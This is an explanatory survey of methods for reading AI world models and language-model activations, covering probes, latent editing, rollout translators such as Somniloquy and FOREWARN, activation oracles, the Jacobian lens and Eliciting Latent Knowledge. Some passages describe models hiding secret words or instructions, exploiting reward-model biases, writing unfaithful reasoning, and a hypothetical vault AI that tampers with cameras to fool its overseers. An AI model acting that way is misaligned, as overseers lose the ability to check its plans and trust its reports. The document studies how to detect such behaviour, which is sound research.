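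Zhang did this in the middle of IRIS's transformer and measured how far the predicted distribution over the next tokens moved. The change grew with the size of the push, with correlations of at least 0.96 for every quantity tested. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations, but the correlations are weaker support than they suggest, because larger disturbances of almost any kind tend to change a network's output more. The measure also captures only how much the prediction changed, not whether the ball moved the right way. Zhang reports no comparison with random directions, which Bush and colleagues needed in their Sokoban experiments because random edits sometimes worked too.

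*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) used a more specific test on transformers that solve cube puzzles. It used probes to overwrite the represented cube with a different one, then counted how often the model's top-ranked move suited the new cube instead of the old one. A random disturbance would rarely produce a move that suited the new cube. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) adds that an edit should be selective, so moving the ball shouldn't also change the score.

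World models raise a further difficulty because each prediction becomes the input for the next, so an edit may fade or grow over successive steps. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *RolloutFaith*, using DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and the transformer-based STORM. Each model made four predictions on its own, received one edit, and then continued for eight more steps. They compared the result with the same rollout without the edit. They tried ten editing methods, two of which used probe directions. As a reference, they also replaced the model's internal state with the one it would have computed from the real image, which isn't possible in practice for an event that hasn't happened yet.

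The table gives the average gain in tile accuracy, in percentage points, over the eight later steps in Crafter, a survival game on a grid of tiles.

| World model | Reference edit | Inverted probe | Normalised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | +10.76 | +0.21 | −1.06 |
| DreamerV3 | +1.24 | +0.19 | +0.32 |
| STORM | +3.62 | +2.06 | +1.44 |

The reference edit improved later predictions in all nine combinations of model and task, and in eight of them it beat the best of the ten methods. Many of the methods' gains were too small to distinguish from zero. So correcting the latent states could improve predictions a lot, but a probe direction is a poor guide to making those corrections. An owner who can read from the latent state that the robot's model has the glass in the wrong place can't yet count on fixing the error by writing in the right position.

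### Memory in DreamerV3

To trace how edits persist, Yao and colleagues restored parts of the state to their original values. The edits persisted through the newest generated image in DIAMOND, through the recurrent memory in DreamerV3, and through both in STORM. Understanding what DreamerV3 will predict several steps from now therefore requires understanding its memory.

Saldyt and Zand compared that memory with the true contents of Crafter scenes and found that information about each material, such as wood or rock, was spread over many of the memory's variables. When they added a training penalty that favoured sparse codes, this information became concentrated in single variables, but the agent earned slightly less reward. Their comparison is qualitative and relies on simple correlations.

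Sobotka, Ijspeert and Bellegarda (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, looked at the network's parameters instead. They searched for small subnetworks, or circuits, that could store and act on memories without the rest of the network. Some kept full task performance with as little as 0.16 per cent of the original parameters. The circuits emerged early in training, and switching off everything outside them even improved agents that hadn't finished training. They also used the circuits to edit the agent's behaviour, with an average success rate of 90 per cent.

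This success rate isn't comparable with the small gains in RolloutFaith because Sobotka and colleagues changed the agent's behavior, while Yao and colleagues tried to correct the model's predictions. Small circuits should make DreamerV3 easier to study. But an overseer can't tell from a list of important parameters whether the robot remembers where the papers are, and a circuit that suffices for one task may leave out what the agent needs in an unfamiliar situation.

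### Comparing rollouts with what actually happens

A probe reads one latent state at a time, so it can't by itself show whether the model will predict the next one correctly. Predicted latent states must match the ones the encoder later produces, which is the first of the two conditions Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider set for a faithful model.

They measure violations of the first condition with latent rollout consistency, or LRC:

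$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = R^2\big(h(x_{\le H}, a_{<H}),\ \hat z_H\big)$$

Here $\hat z_H$ is the latent state that the model predicts $H$ steps ahead without new observations, and $h(x_{\le H}, a_{<H})$ is the one its encoder computes from the real observations up to that step. A score of 100 per cent means that the two match exactly, and 0 means that the prediction is no better than using the average latent state. LRC can't detect when a model violates the second condition, that different states have different latent vectors. If a model encoded every room almost identically, its latent states could still be easy to predict. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also probed the latent states for physical quantities.

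They tested three world models: DreamerV3, which learns from image reconstruction and reward; TD-MPC2, which learns from reward but not reconstruction; and LeWM, which learns from neither. The tasks were swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a moving cart (CartPole), and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm. They trained four copies of each model on images and four on the true physical state, and tested predictions on 1,000 episodes of random movement per task.

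With the true state as input, all three models made good predictions over ten steps in CartPole, with LRC between 95 and 100 per cent. With images as input, LRC fell to 63.8 per cent for DreamerV3 and 29.6 per cent for TD-MPC2, but LeWM still reached 96.7 per cent. Reward followed a different pattern. The table includes versions of two models that received a single image plus the true velocities.

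| CartPole model and input | LRC, 10 steps | LRC, 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, one image and velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM, true state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM, one image and velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 earned almost as much reward with a 30-step LRC of 5 per cent as with one of 83 per cent. Its training on reward may have taught it shortcuts that work for this task without accurate long predictions. LeWM performed poorly even though its predictions were accurate over 30 steps. It depends on its rollouts to choose actions, and swinging up the pole takes longer than 30 steps.

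### Why position is easier to read than velocity

Much of the error was related to speed. The probe errors that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measured were mostly 0–7% of the shuffled-label control's error for positions and angles, and 3–22% for velocities. Models trained on images encoded velocity much less accurately than models that received it directly, and prediction errors were largest when the cart or pole was moving fast.

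A position error and a velocity error of the same size have very different consequences. Suppose the wine glass has tipped over and is rolling across the table at 1 metre per second. The latent state encodes its position exactly, so a position probe applied at this point would find no error, but it encodes the speed as 0.9 metres per second, which is 10 per cent too low. After 30 steps of 0.02 seconds each, the glass has rolled 60 centimetres, but the model predicts 54. If the edge of the table was 57 centimetres away, the real glass is already falling while the model predicts that it is still on the table.

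To test how much of the problem came from missing velocities, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave the image-based models the true velocities as an extra input. The ten-step LRC of TD-MPC2 rose from 29.6 to 80.8 per cent. For DreamerV3 it fell from 63.8 to 37.9 per cent, perhaps because the part of the model that predicts without observations had no access to the added velocities. Missing velocities therefore explain only some of the gap between images and true states.

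Another cause is that images present the physical state in awkward coordinates. The researchers isolated this effect by scrambling the five numbers that describe CartPole's state through up to three layers of a reversible nonlinear function. The scrambling lost no information, but LeWM solved the task only with one layer or none. Its position error rose from about 0.5 per cent with one layer to above 1.5 per cent with two, so even a small probe error may be too large for control.

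### Perfect probes on a model with wrong dynamics

To show that probes can miss a failure entirely, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider built cases in which they knew what was wrong. A planner controlled CartPole using the true simulator, rather than a learned model, as its world model. The researchers then corrupted one part of the system at a time with noise of up to half of each variable's normal scale.

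In the first case, the latent state was the true state, and noise affected only the transitions. Probes necessarily scored an $R^2$ of 1 at every noise level, because each encoded state contained the right answer. The planner's reward still fell along with LRC, because its rollouts led to the wrong states. Scrambling the state reversibly changed only the results for linear probes, which now did badly even without noise, while nonlinear probes still scored 1.

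When the researchers instead kept the transitions exact and added noise to the encoder, LRC collapsed, but the probes still scored well and reward could stay high. A low LRC means that the predicted and encoded states disagree, but it doesn't identify which is wrong, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider recommend looking at LRC, probes and reward together. To check a robot's plan, it also helps to apply the probe to predicted states and compare the results with what later happens, since that tests the forecast the owner will read.

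### Predicting the effects of actions

Checking a plan also requires the model to predict what difference an action makes. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested this by applying the same actions in a simulator and in the model, starting from the same states. Vakalis interpreted the model's prediction only if a probe could read the relevant quantity from real states and detect the real effect of the actions.

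In Cheetah, a simulated running task, the quantity was the torso's speed after five steps. Probes read the current speed from three LeWM models with an $R^2$ of about 0.6. For the predicted effects of actions, $R^2$ was between −6.33 and −3.36, which is worse than predicting that the actions do nothing. The overall predicted change in the latent state pointed in roughly the right direction, but the part that encoded speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and about twice as large. A general measure of rollout error could easily fail to detect this.

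The finding has limits. In Cheetah the probe captured only a small part of the real effects ($R^2$ between 0.13 and 0.20), so the test was noisy. In a task about spinning a hinged object, where the probe captured most of the real effect, only one of three LeWM models did worse than predicting no effect. In Cheetah, none of the five models of another type, PreJEPA, failed as badly. But every model that qualified for the test predicted the outcomes less accurately than the same probe could read them from the real final states.

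Vakalis also found that in DreamerV3, the current value of the tested quantity was readable from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible latent codes, but not reliably from the code it then samples or from its recurrent memory. A failed probe on one part of a model is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

A planner can fail even when the latent vectors contain the information it needs and a probe can read it. LeWM's standard planner picks the rollout whose final latent vector is closest to the goal image's. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, compared four versions of LeWM on PushT, a task of pushing a block into place. Probe scores for the state and the actions differed by at most 0.03 in $R^2$, but success rates ranged from 49.3 to 92.7 per cent. The versions encoded nearly the same information but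 arranged it differently in latent space, and the arrangement determined which plans the planner measured as close to the goal.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider instead changed how the planner scores rollouts. They used a probe to convert each predicted latent state into positions, angles and velocities, and scored plans by how far those quantities were from the goal. LeWM earned more reward when plans were scored with these readable quantities than with distances between latent vectors.

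## Translating latent states and plans into sentences

A probe returns one number about one latent state. The owner would have to combine many such numbers across every step of a rollout to find out what the cleaning robot will do with the papers. A translator takes the whole sequence of latent states and produces a sentence, such as "the papers go in the bin". Barker and Leonetti built one for Dreamer and called it Somniloquy, which means sleep talking, because researchers call planning inside Dreamer's world model "dreaming".

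### How Somniloquy turns a rollout into a sentence

Somniloquy treats the problem as machine translation, with latent states as the source language and English as the target. It adds a transformer to DreamerV3.

1. Dreamer supplies a sequence of latent states, 16 in the main experiments.
2. A linear layer converts each latent state into a vector of fixed length.
3. The transformer's encoder turns these vectors into a new sequence, in which each vector can reflect the whole rollout.
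4. The transformer's decoder produces the sentence one word at a time, choosing each word based on the encoded sequence and the words so far.

To train the translator, Barker and Leonetti needed latent sequences paired with correct sentences. Nobody knows what the latent vectors mean, so for each environment they wrote a program, called a narrator, that reads the simulator's true state over the same steps and describes it by fixed rules. A narrator for the cleaning robot might detect that the papers moved from the floor to the bin and output "the robot puts the papers in the bin". The translator learns to produce the same sentence from the latent states alone.

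The narrator needs the true state throughout training, but not afterwards. A simulator can easily provide it, but for a robot that learns from recordings of real homes, people or a vision-language model would have to write the descriptions. The translator can use only the narrator's words, so if the narrator has no word for wine, the translator can never warn about a wine spill. And because the target sentences describe the room rather than the latent vector, the translator can do well by guessing what usually happens. This is one way a reporter can end up giving the answers a person would expect.

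The whole system minimises a combined loss,

$$L = \beta_{\text{pred}}L_{\text{pred}} + \beta_{\text{dyn}}L_{\text{dyn}} + \beta_{\text{rep}}L_{\text{rep}} + \beta_{\text{trans}}L_{\text{trans}}$$

The first three terms come from Dreamer and train it to reconstruct observations, predict rewards and predict its next latent state. The last term is small when the translator assigns high probability to the narrator's words. Barker and Leonetti set its weight to 10, which made it about as large as the reconstruction loss.

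By default, the translation loss trains both the translator and Dreamer's world model, so Dreamer learns latent states that are easier to put into words. In a comparison version, the loss trained only the translator. The translations were about as good, which suggests that Dreamer's ordinary latent states already contained most of what the narrators described. When the translation loss also shaped the world model, the agent earned higher and more consistent reward in a simulated kitchen, but there was no significant difference in Crafter. The version that trains only the translator is more useful to an overseer who has to interpret a model someone else has already trained.

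### Comparing translated plans with what happened

Checking a translation directly against the latent states would require already knowing what those states mean. Barker and Leonetti instead translated a 16-step plan, carried it out, and compared the translation with the narrator's description of what happened. They measured the similarity with BLEU-4, which ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on how many of the translation's sequences of one to four words also occur in the narrator's description.

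The scores stayed high throughout training in Crafter but were lower and more variable in the kitchen, which was built in the home simulator AI2THOR. The Crafter world was the same in every episode of a run, so we can't infer from the Crafter scores how well the translator would work in unfamiliar surroundings.

BLEU-4 is also a lenient measure for this purpose. Suppose the translation is "the glass goes to the kitchen and the papers go in the drawer", but the papers really go in the bin. Twelve of the 13 words match, as do 11 of 12 pairs, 10 of 11 triples and 9 of 10 sequences of four. BLEU-4 takes the geometric mean of these fractions, which is 0.91, even though the translation is wrong about where the papers go, which is what the owner cares about. Barker and Leonetti report only small differences between BLEU-4 and other common translation metrics, but they did not separately score whether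 each object ended up in the right place.

In an environment with random outcomes, a correct translation can differ from what happens next. Barker and Leonetti therefore built a grid world with teleporters that send the agent to one of several places at random. They translated 30 rollouts from each starting state and compared the frequencies in the translations with the true probabilities, using the total variation distance:

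$$\mathrm{TVD}(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Suppose an action moves the agent north or east with equal probability. If 18 of 30 translations contain "I will move North" and 12 contain "I will move East", the estimated probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and the distance is $\tfrac12(0.1+0.1) = 0.1$. If every translation predicted north, the distance would be 0.5. Even a perfect model and translator would have an average distance of about 0.07, because 30 random samples rarely split exactly in half.

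Barker and Leonetti call the match in their experiment only somewhat accurate. The measure compares overall frequencies, so it would miss a translator that wrote "north" for eastward rollouts as often as it wrote "east" for northward ones. An owner who reads a single translated rollout also needs to know that it describes one possible outcome. If the robot's model gives the glass a 30 per cent chance of tipping over, about seven in ten translations will describe a glass that stays upright.

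### Training a policy from a sentence

The translator can also turn a goal stated in language into a reward function, so the environment doesn't have to supply a reward. The agent gets a reward of 1 at the first step where the translation of the rollout so far implies the goal, and 0 at every other step. For example, if the goal is to put the papers on the desk, and the translation is "the robot carries the papers" after nine steps and adds "and puts the papers on the desk" after ten, the tenth state earns the reward.

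Barker and Leonetti tested this in a small grid room with several coloured objects. They trained Somniloquy on 50,000 steps of random movement, froze it, and trained four policies entirely inside the world model, one each to go to the red key, the blue ball, the green ball and the purple box. After 100 policy updates, every policy reached its goal in all of its test episodes in the real environment.

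Policies trained on the true reward for each goal also succeeded every time, as did policies trained with a cruder rule, which translated the whole rollout and gave the reward to its last state. The cruder rule slowed learning inside the model because it also rewarded whatever the agent did after reaching the goal. The test shows that translated rewards can work, but it was too easy to reveal differences between the finished policies.

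Somniloquy counts a goal as implied if its exact words appear in the translation. This is safe only because the researchers controlled the narrator's phrasing. Without that control, "the robot did not put the papers on the desk" would earn the reward for "put the papers on the desk". Goals also have to use concepts the narrator can express.

### Separating bad forecasts from bad translations

When a translated plan and its outcome disagree, Barker and Leonetti can't tell whether the world model or the translator was wrong. They list this as one of the main limitations of their work. Errors in the two can also cancel out and produce a perfect score.

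Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *From Foresight to Forethought*, made a comparison that partly separates these errors. Their system, FOREWARN, controls a real robot arm. They trained a Dreamer world model on about 300 recorded attempts per task, froze it, and connected it through a linear layer to Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, an existing vision-language model with 11 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the language model on handwritten descriptions that included details such as whether the gripper held a cup by its handle. Barker and Leonetti note that this approach uses orders of magnitude more parameters for translation than their own.

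For comparison, Wu and colleagues also gave the language model latent states that Dreamer's encoder computed from real images of what happened. Errors in these descriptions can't be due to wrong forecasts. The table gives the share of descriptions that the researchers themselves judged correct in tasks that involved picking up a cup and a bag of chips.

| Input to the language model | Cup | Bag |
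|---|---|---|
| Latent states from real future images | 92% | 77% |
| Latent states predicted by Dreamer (FOREWARN) | 87% | 75% |
| Current image and planned actions, no world model | 37% | 36% |
| Real future images, read by GPT-4o | 61% | 43% |
| Images decoded from Dreamer's predictions, read by GPT-4o | 36% | 33% |

Using the real outcome instead of Dreamer's forecast improved the descriptions by only 5 points for the cup and 2 for the bag. Most errors in the bag task therefore seem to come from the encoder losing detail or the language model translating the latent states incorrectly. The results for GPT-4o are less informative because, unlike FOREWARN's language model, it was not trained on these tasks.

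FOREWARN uses its descriptions to choose what the robot does. A separate policy proposes action plans, which the system groups into six candidates. The language model describes the predicted outcome of each, then picks the description that best fits the task. In 20 trials per task, this raised success from 30 to 80 per cent for the cup, 20 to 70 for the bag, and 10 to 70 for moving a fork into a bowl.

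A classifier that read the latent states without producing any text did as well as FOREWARN on these tasks. But when the researchers changed the instructions, for example by adding that the cup's handle was covered in oil, the classifier succeeded in 0 to 20 per cent of trials, while FOREWARN succeeded in 60 to 80 per cent. This is good evidence that language descriptions are useful for more than letting people read the plan, since the system could apply new criteria to the descriptions without retraining. Each decision took 3.7 seconds, which is quick enough for an owner with ten seconds to object but slow for continuous control.

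### Predicting outcomes without a rollout

*Describe-Then-Act* (Pappa, Romani et al., 2026) speeds this up by leaving out the world model's rollout. Its system, DILLO, gives a small language model the policy's current latent state and planned actions. The language model outputs a description of what will happen and a verdict, which is positive if the actions advance the task and negative if they lead to stalling, erratic movement or failure.

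A larger vision-language model generates the training sentences from the images recorded during the actions, the exact positions of the gripper and objects, and whether the attempt succeeded. Training for the smaller model starts with the layers that feed latent states and actions into it, then moves to the descriptions, and then to the verdicts. The training data includes attempts by policies that succeeded about 20, 50 and 80 per cent of the time, so that it contains near misses as well as obvious failures.

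DILLO makes its own forecast from what the policy has encoded, rather than translating a plan as Somniloquy does. The policy may never have computed the outcome DILLO describes. The DILLO paper distinguishes predicting an action's consequences from explaining the agent's reasoning. If DILLO outputs "the glass will fall", the owner has a useful warning but doesn't know whether the robot's policy also predicted the fall.

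In use, the policy proposes five short action sequences, and the agent carries out one that receives a positive verdict. Pappa and colleagues tested this on three MetaWorld tasks, each with its own policy, and on five LIBERO task sets, where a single policy follows language instructions. The DILLO columns give success rates with language models of 1 billion and 4 billion parameters.

| Task or task set | Policy alone | DILLO, 1B | DILLO, 4B |
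|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer | 65.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Sweep-Into | 80.0% | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| Drawer-Open | 75.0% | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 86.0% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 82.0% | 86.5% | 88.0% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 70.0% | 76.0% | 73.0% |
| LIBERO-10 | 64.0% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| LIBERO-90 | 71.4% | 68.6% | 70.5% |

The gains are real but smaller overall than the paper's average of 9.3 percentage points. That figure matches the average gain of the better model on each task, with LIBERO-90 left out. Over all eight rows, the larger model gained 7.0 points and the smaller one 4.0. Each MetaWorld result comes from 20 episodes, so the improvement on Soccer is three extra successes. In further tests on LIBERO-90, rejecting too many plans lowered success by 4.4 points, while moderate rejection raised it by 1.7.

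The paper argues that latent states can be better than images for predicting outcomes, but the evidence is mixed. On a measure of whether descriptions gave the right directions of movement, the larger DILLO model scored 0.705 on Drawer-Open, against 0.609 for a similar language model that saw the actual future image. The model that saw the future image scored higher on the other seven tasks or task sets, though the figures for LIBERO-90 are uncertain because that row is identical in the paper's two results tables.

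DILLO adds 0.26 seconds per decision with the smaller model and 0.38 with the larger. If all five proposals get a negative verdict, the robot still carries out one of them to avoid stalling, so DILLO doesn't work as a veto. Stopping would probably be better when a fragile object such as a wine glass is at risk.

### Asking questions about a language model's activations

An agent built on a language model usually has no separate world model that produces rollouts. Any predictions it makes about the consequences of its actions are somewhere in its activations, the vectors that pass from layer to layer as it processes text. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about these vectors.

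An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder words, and the researchers add the activations at the placeholders' positions. If $v$ is an activation from the model under study and $h$ the oracle's own vector at the placeholder, the new vector is

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The formula scales $v$ to the length of $h$, so activations of different sizes have a similar influence. The oracle trained on about a million examples. Some were questions about a model's instructions, and some were yes-or-no questions about a text. Others required the oracle to predict the words before or after the ones that had produced the activations, a task that needs no human labels.

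Karvonen and colleagues checked the oracle's answers on models in which researchers had deliberately hidden something. In one test, a model gave hints about a secret word but had learned never to write it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, the oracle identified hidden instructions 59 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent.

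An oracle can also appear to read a model's knowledge when it has only reconstructed the prompt from the activations and answered from that. To rule this out, the researchers fine-tuned models on facts about 100 fictional people, then took activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. Oracles for openly available models answered correctly about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent without oracle training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. The oracles therefore recovered some knowledge that wasn't in the prompt, but much less than the fine-tuned models had, since those models answered correctly over 80 per cent of the time when asked directly. This may be partly because a model doesn't retrieve every fact it has learned about a person whenever it processes their name.

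The oracles often give wrong answers, and because they aren't trained to express uncertainty, a guess looks the same as a well-supported answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites later tests on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. As one remedy, it describes sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree often enough, but this won't catch an error the oracle makes every time.

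An oracle's failure to mention something, like a probe's failure to detect it, is weak evidence that the model lacks the information. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what the oracle can put into words, and studies oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle's answer can also depend on how the question is phrased. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used an oracle to investigate whether a model represented its situation as a test or as real use. It presented the two options in both orders, because an oracle may be biased towards whichever comes last, and took activations from three depths of the network. A newer training recipe in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) supplies activations from every layer at once.

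### Finding the words a model is disposed to produce

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read activations without training a translator. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation would affect the words the model produces, now or later. For each layer $\ell$ they compute the average effect on the final layer,

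$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where $t$ is the position of the activation and $t'$ any position from there on, and the average covers 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The highest scores show what the activation generally disposes the model to write, even if it doesn't write it this time.

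This approach needs no target sentences, so no narrator can limit or bias it. However, it produces a ranked list of words rather than a statement. If a household agent's list contained "papers" and "bin", the owner couldn't tell whether the agent was going to throw the papers away or keep them out of the bin.

Gurnee and colleagues checked the lens by changing the activations. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the new item into the model's top five answers 88 per cent of the time.

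They also split the model's representation of each concept into a part built from the lens's directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, yet swapping it worked 59 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent for the remainder at the same strength. When the researchers stopped the remainder from influencing the lens directions in later layers, its effect on these answers fell to zero. These results are much stronger evidence than a readable list alone, because they show that the model uses the lens directions when it reports a concept.

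The lens can also show computation that doesn't appear in the model's output. When the model was told to evaluate $3^2-2$ silently while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". In a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". Such readouts could help an investigator who suspects that an agent has learned the wrong goal.

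But the lens misses information that the model uses but isn't disposed to name. When the model had to continue a passage where the grammar required an adjective, it supplied one, but "adjective" did not appear in the lens. The word appeared only when the model was asked for the part of speech. The directions the lens picks out never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in activations, and each stands for a single word or fragment. So an empty or harmless-looking list can't show that an agent has no harmful plan.

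Outsiders have examined the work to some extent. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers, which led to changes in the report. *J-Space*, a Hugging Face article, reproduces a small example on an open model.

### Why a chain of thought is not a translation

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, which is called a chain of thought. This text is part of the model's output, and nothing in how the model produces it ensures that it describes the computation behind the answer. A translator instead takes the model's activations as input, so researchers can test it by planting information in the activations or changing them.

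*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) illustrates the difference with a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A faithful chain of thought would mention that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, and the activations would pass through the same steps. Research that traces a model's internal computations has found cases like this, where the intermediate step occurs internally whether or not the model writes it down. It has also found cases where the model wrote a plausible argument for a conclusion it had reached in another way, and a reader can't tell from the text alone which has happened.

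A written chain of thought can influence what an agent does, because the model's earlier words are part of the input for its next ones. If a household agent writes "put the papers on the desk", that sentence may well make it more likely to do so. The sentence is then evidence about the plan, but it may leave out what the agent expects to happen to a glass in its path.

Information can also be lost without any misleading argument. *Imagine, Don't Narrate* tested three small language models on simulated conversations with known values for hidden factors such as trust and resistance. All three models had learned internally how these factors change, but by the fifth step their written predictions had lost 89 to 100 per cent of that signal. An overseer who read only those predictions would have concluded that the models understood almost nothing about the conversations. The models had at most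 350 million parameters, and larger ones may lose less.

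## Why a trained translator may report what people would believe

Somniloquy could learn from correct sentences because its narrator read the simulator's true state. In a real home, people would have to supply the answers, and they can only label what they can see or work out. A reporter trained on their answers might learn to describe what the robot's world model represents, or it might learn to predict what a person watching the camera would say. Both would get the same score in training. In the second case, the reporter would report to the owner that the papers are on the desk whenever they appear to be there, even if they are not.

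Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. They call the knowledge latent because the model uses it to make predictions but doesn't state it.

### A vault, a camera and a fake diamond

Their example is SmartVault, an AI system that guards a diamond by operating a building full of sensors and actuators. It plans at decision time in three steps.

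1. A predictor, which is a world model, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage it expects to follow.
2. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, and another model learns to predict their judgements.
3. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out the one with the best predicted judgement.

Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by the footage. One sequence might stop a thief and another might swap the diamond for a convincing fake. If both lead to the same footage, both get the same score.

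The predictor has to distinguish them, though. When a plan makes the camera show a recording, the predictor can forecast the footage correctly only if something in its computation reflects the tampering. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but they count a case as a failure only if the model understands the question, its answer is unambiguously wrong, and there is good evidence that it knows better, such as correct predictions of the visible effects of an event it denies.

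More cameras would make cheating harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, because people would need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI. They would rather attach a reporter to the predictor and ask the reporter, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The reporter can use everything the predictor has computed.

### Two Bayes nets and two ways to answer

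To work out what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the person both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram whose nodes are uncertain quantities. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Inference means using the known values of some nodes to calculate the probabilities of the others.

Suppose the person's net has nodes for whether a theft happened, whether someone tampered with the camera, and what the footage shows. The person thinks that thefts happen in 1 case out of 100 and that the thief tampers with the camera in 1 theft out of 10. The footage shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if a thief has tampered with the camera. After seeing a diamond on screen, the person's probability of a theft is

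$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.1}{0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.1} \approx 0.001$$

The predictor's net might have a node for each point in space, recording what is there, and nodes for voltages in the camera's wiring, but no node for theft. Given an action sequence that the person can't interpret, the predictor might assign probability 0.99 to the diamond ending up outside the building.

The direct translator works out the person's nodes from the predictor's. It finds the diamond's location, checks whether that counts as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack", and reports a 0.99 probability of theft. The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, runs the person's inference on them, and reports a probability of 0.001.

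Real networks don't reason with one tidy Bayes net, but Christiano and colleagues reply that a predictor could work this way at least in part, so a training method meant to work for any predictor has to work for this one. They test methods in a game where a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which it produces a bad reporter. The breaker doesn't have to show that the situation is likely, so the counterexamples show that a method could fail but give little evidence of how often it would.

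### Which answers people can check

The table shows both reporters' answers to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", assuming that a tampered camera always shows the diamond in place and that the tampering leaves no visible trace.

| Diamond | Camera | Footage | Human simulator | Direct translator | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Working | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
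| Stolen | Working | Empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| Present | Tampered with | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only by luck |
| Stolen | Tampered with | Diamond | Yes | No | No |

The two reporters disagree only when the diamond is gone and the camera hides it, and people would get that case wrong. If asked whether the camera shows what is really in the room, the reporters would also disagree when the diamond is present and the camera isn't working, but people would get that wrong too. Leaving out cases where the labellers feel unsure doesn't help, because good tampering leaves them confident. If the training data contains only cases that people label correctly, both reporters fit it perfectly.

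Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator. Suppose 20 of 10,000 training examples are thefts that nobody noticed, so people labelled them "yes". The human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator is marked wrong on those 20 for answering truthfully. Christiano and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming error-free labels, and still find no method that always works.

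Someone who knows more than the camera shows can provide better labels. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then record what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the label wrong, but one that simulates an observer who checks all 100 gets it right. The second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

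AI assistants could teach the operator some of that physics. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that such assistants are honest, but object that training them might take far more computing power than training the predictor did. A method that needed so much more wouldn't count as a solution, because developers could build the unsafe system with much less. Imitative generalisation searches for the best model that people could use themselves, but that model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond".

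### Penalising size, effort and late information

If the labels can't separate the two reporters, their inner workings might. A training algorithm can minimise

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda \, C$$

where $L_{\text{answers}}$ measures wrong answers, $C$ is a penalty on some feature of the reporter, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. When two reporters answer the training questions equally well, the one with the smaller penalty wins.

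The simplest penalty is on complexity. A human simulator must model how a person reasons, while a direct translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor. But those rules get longer as the predictor's ontology differs more from ours. For example, the people in a room are harder to find in a model made of molecules than in one made of solid objects, and harder still in one made of atoms. If simulating a person takes a million parameters, the penalty favours a direct translator that needs 100,000 but not one that needs two million.

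A penalty on computing time looks better, because the direct translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done, while the human simulator has to run the person's inference from scratch. It can still fail, because in a predictor with $10^{13}$ nodes, even looking up an answer might require combining a great many of them, and the inference problems in the training data may be easy enough for the human simulator to solve quickly. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample less conclusive than the one for complexity. Training data with hard enough inference problems might give the direct translator a lasting advantage, but they leave open how to build such data.

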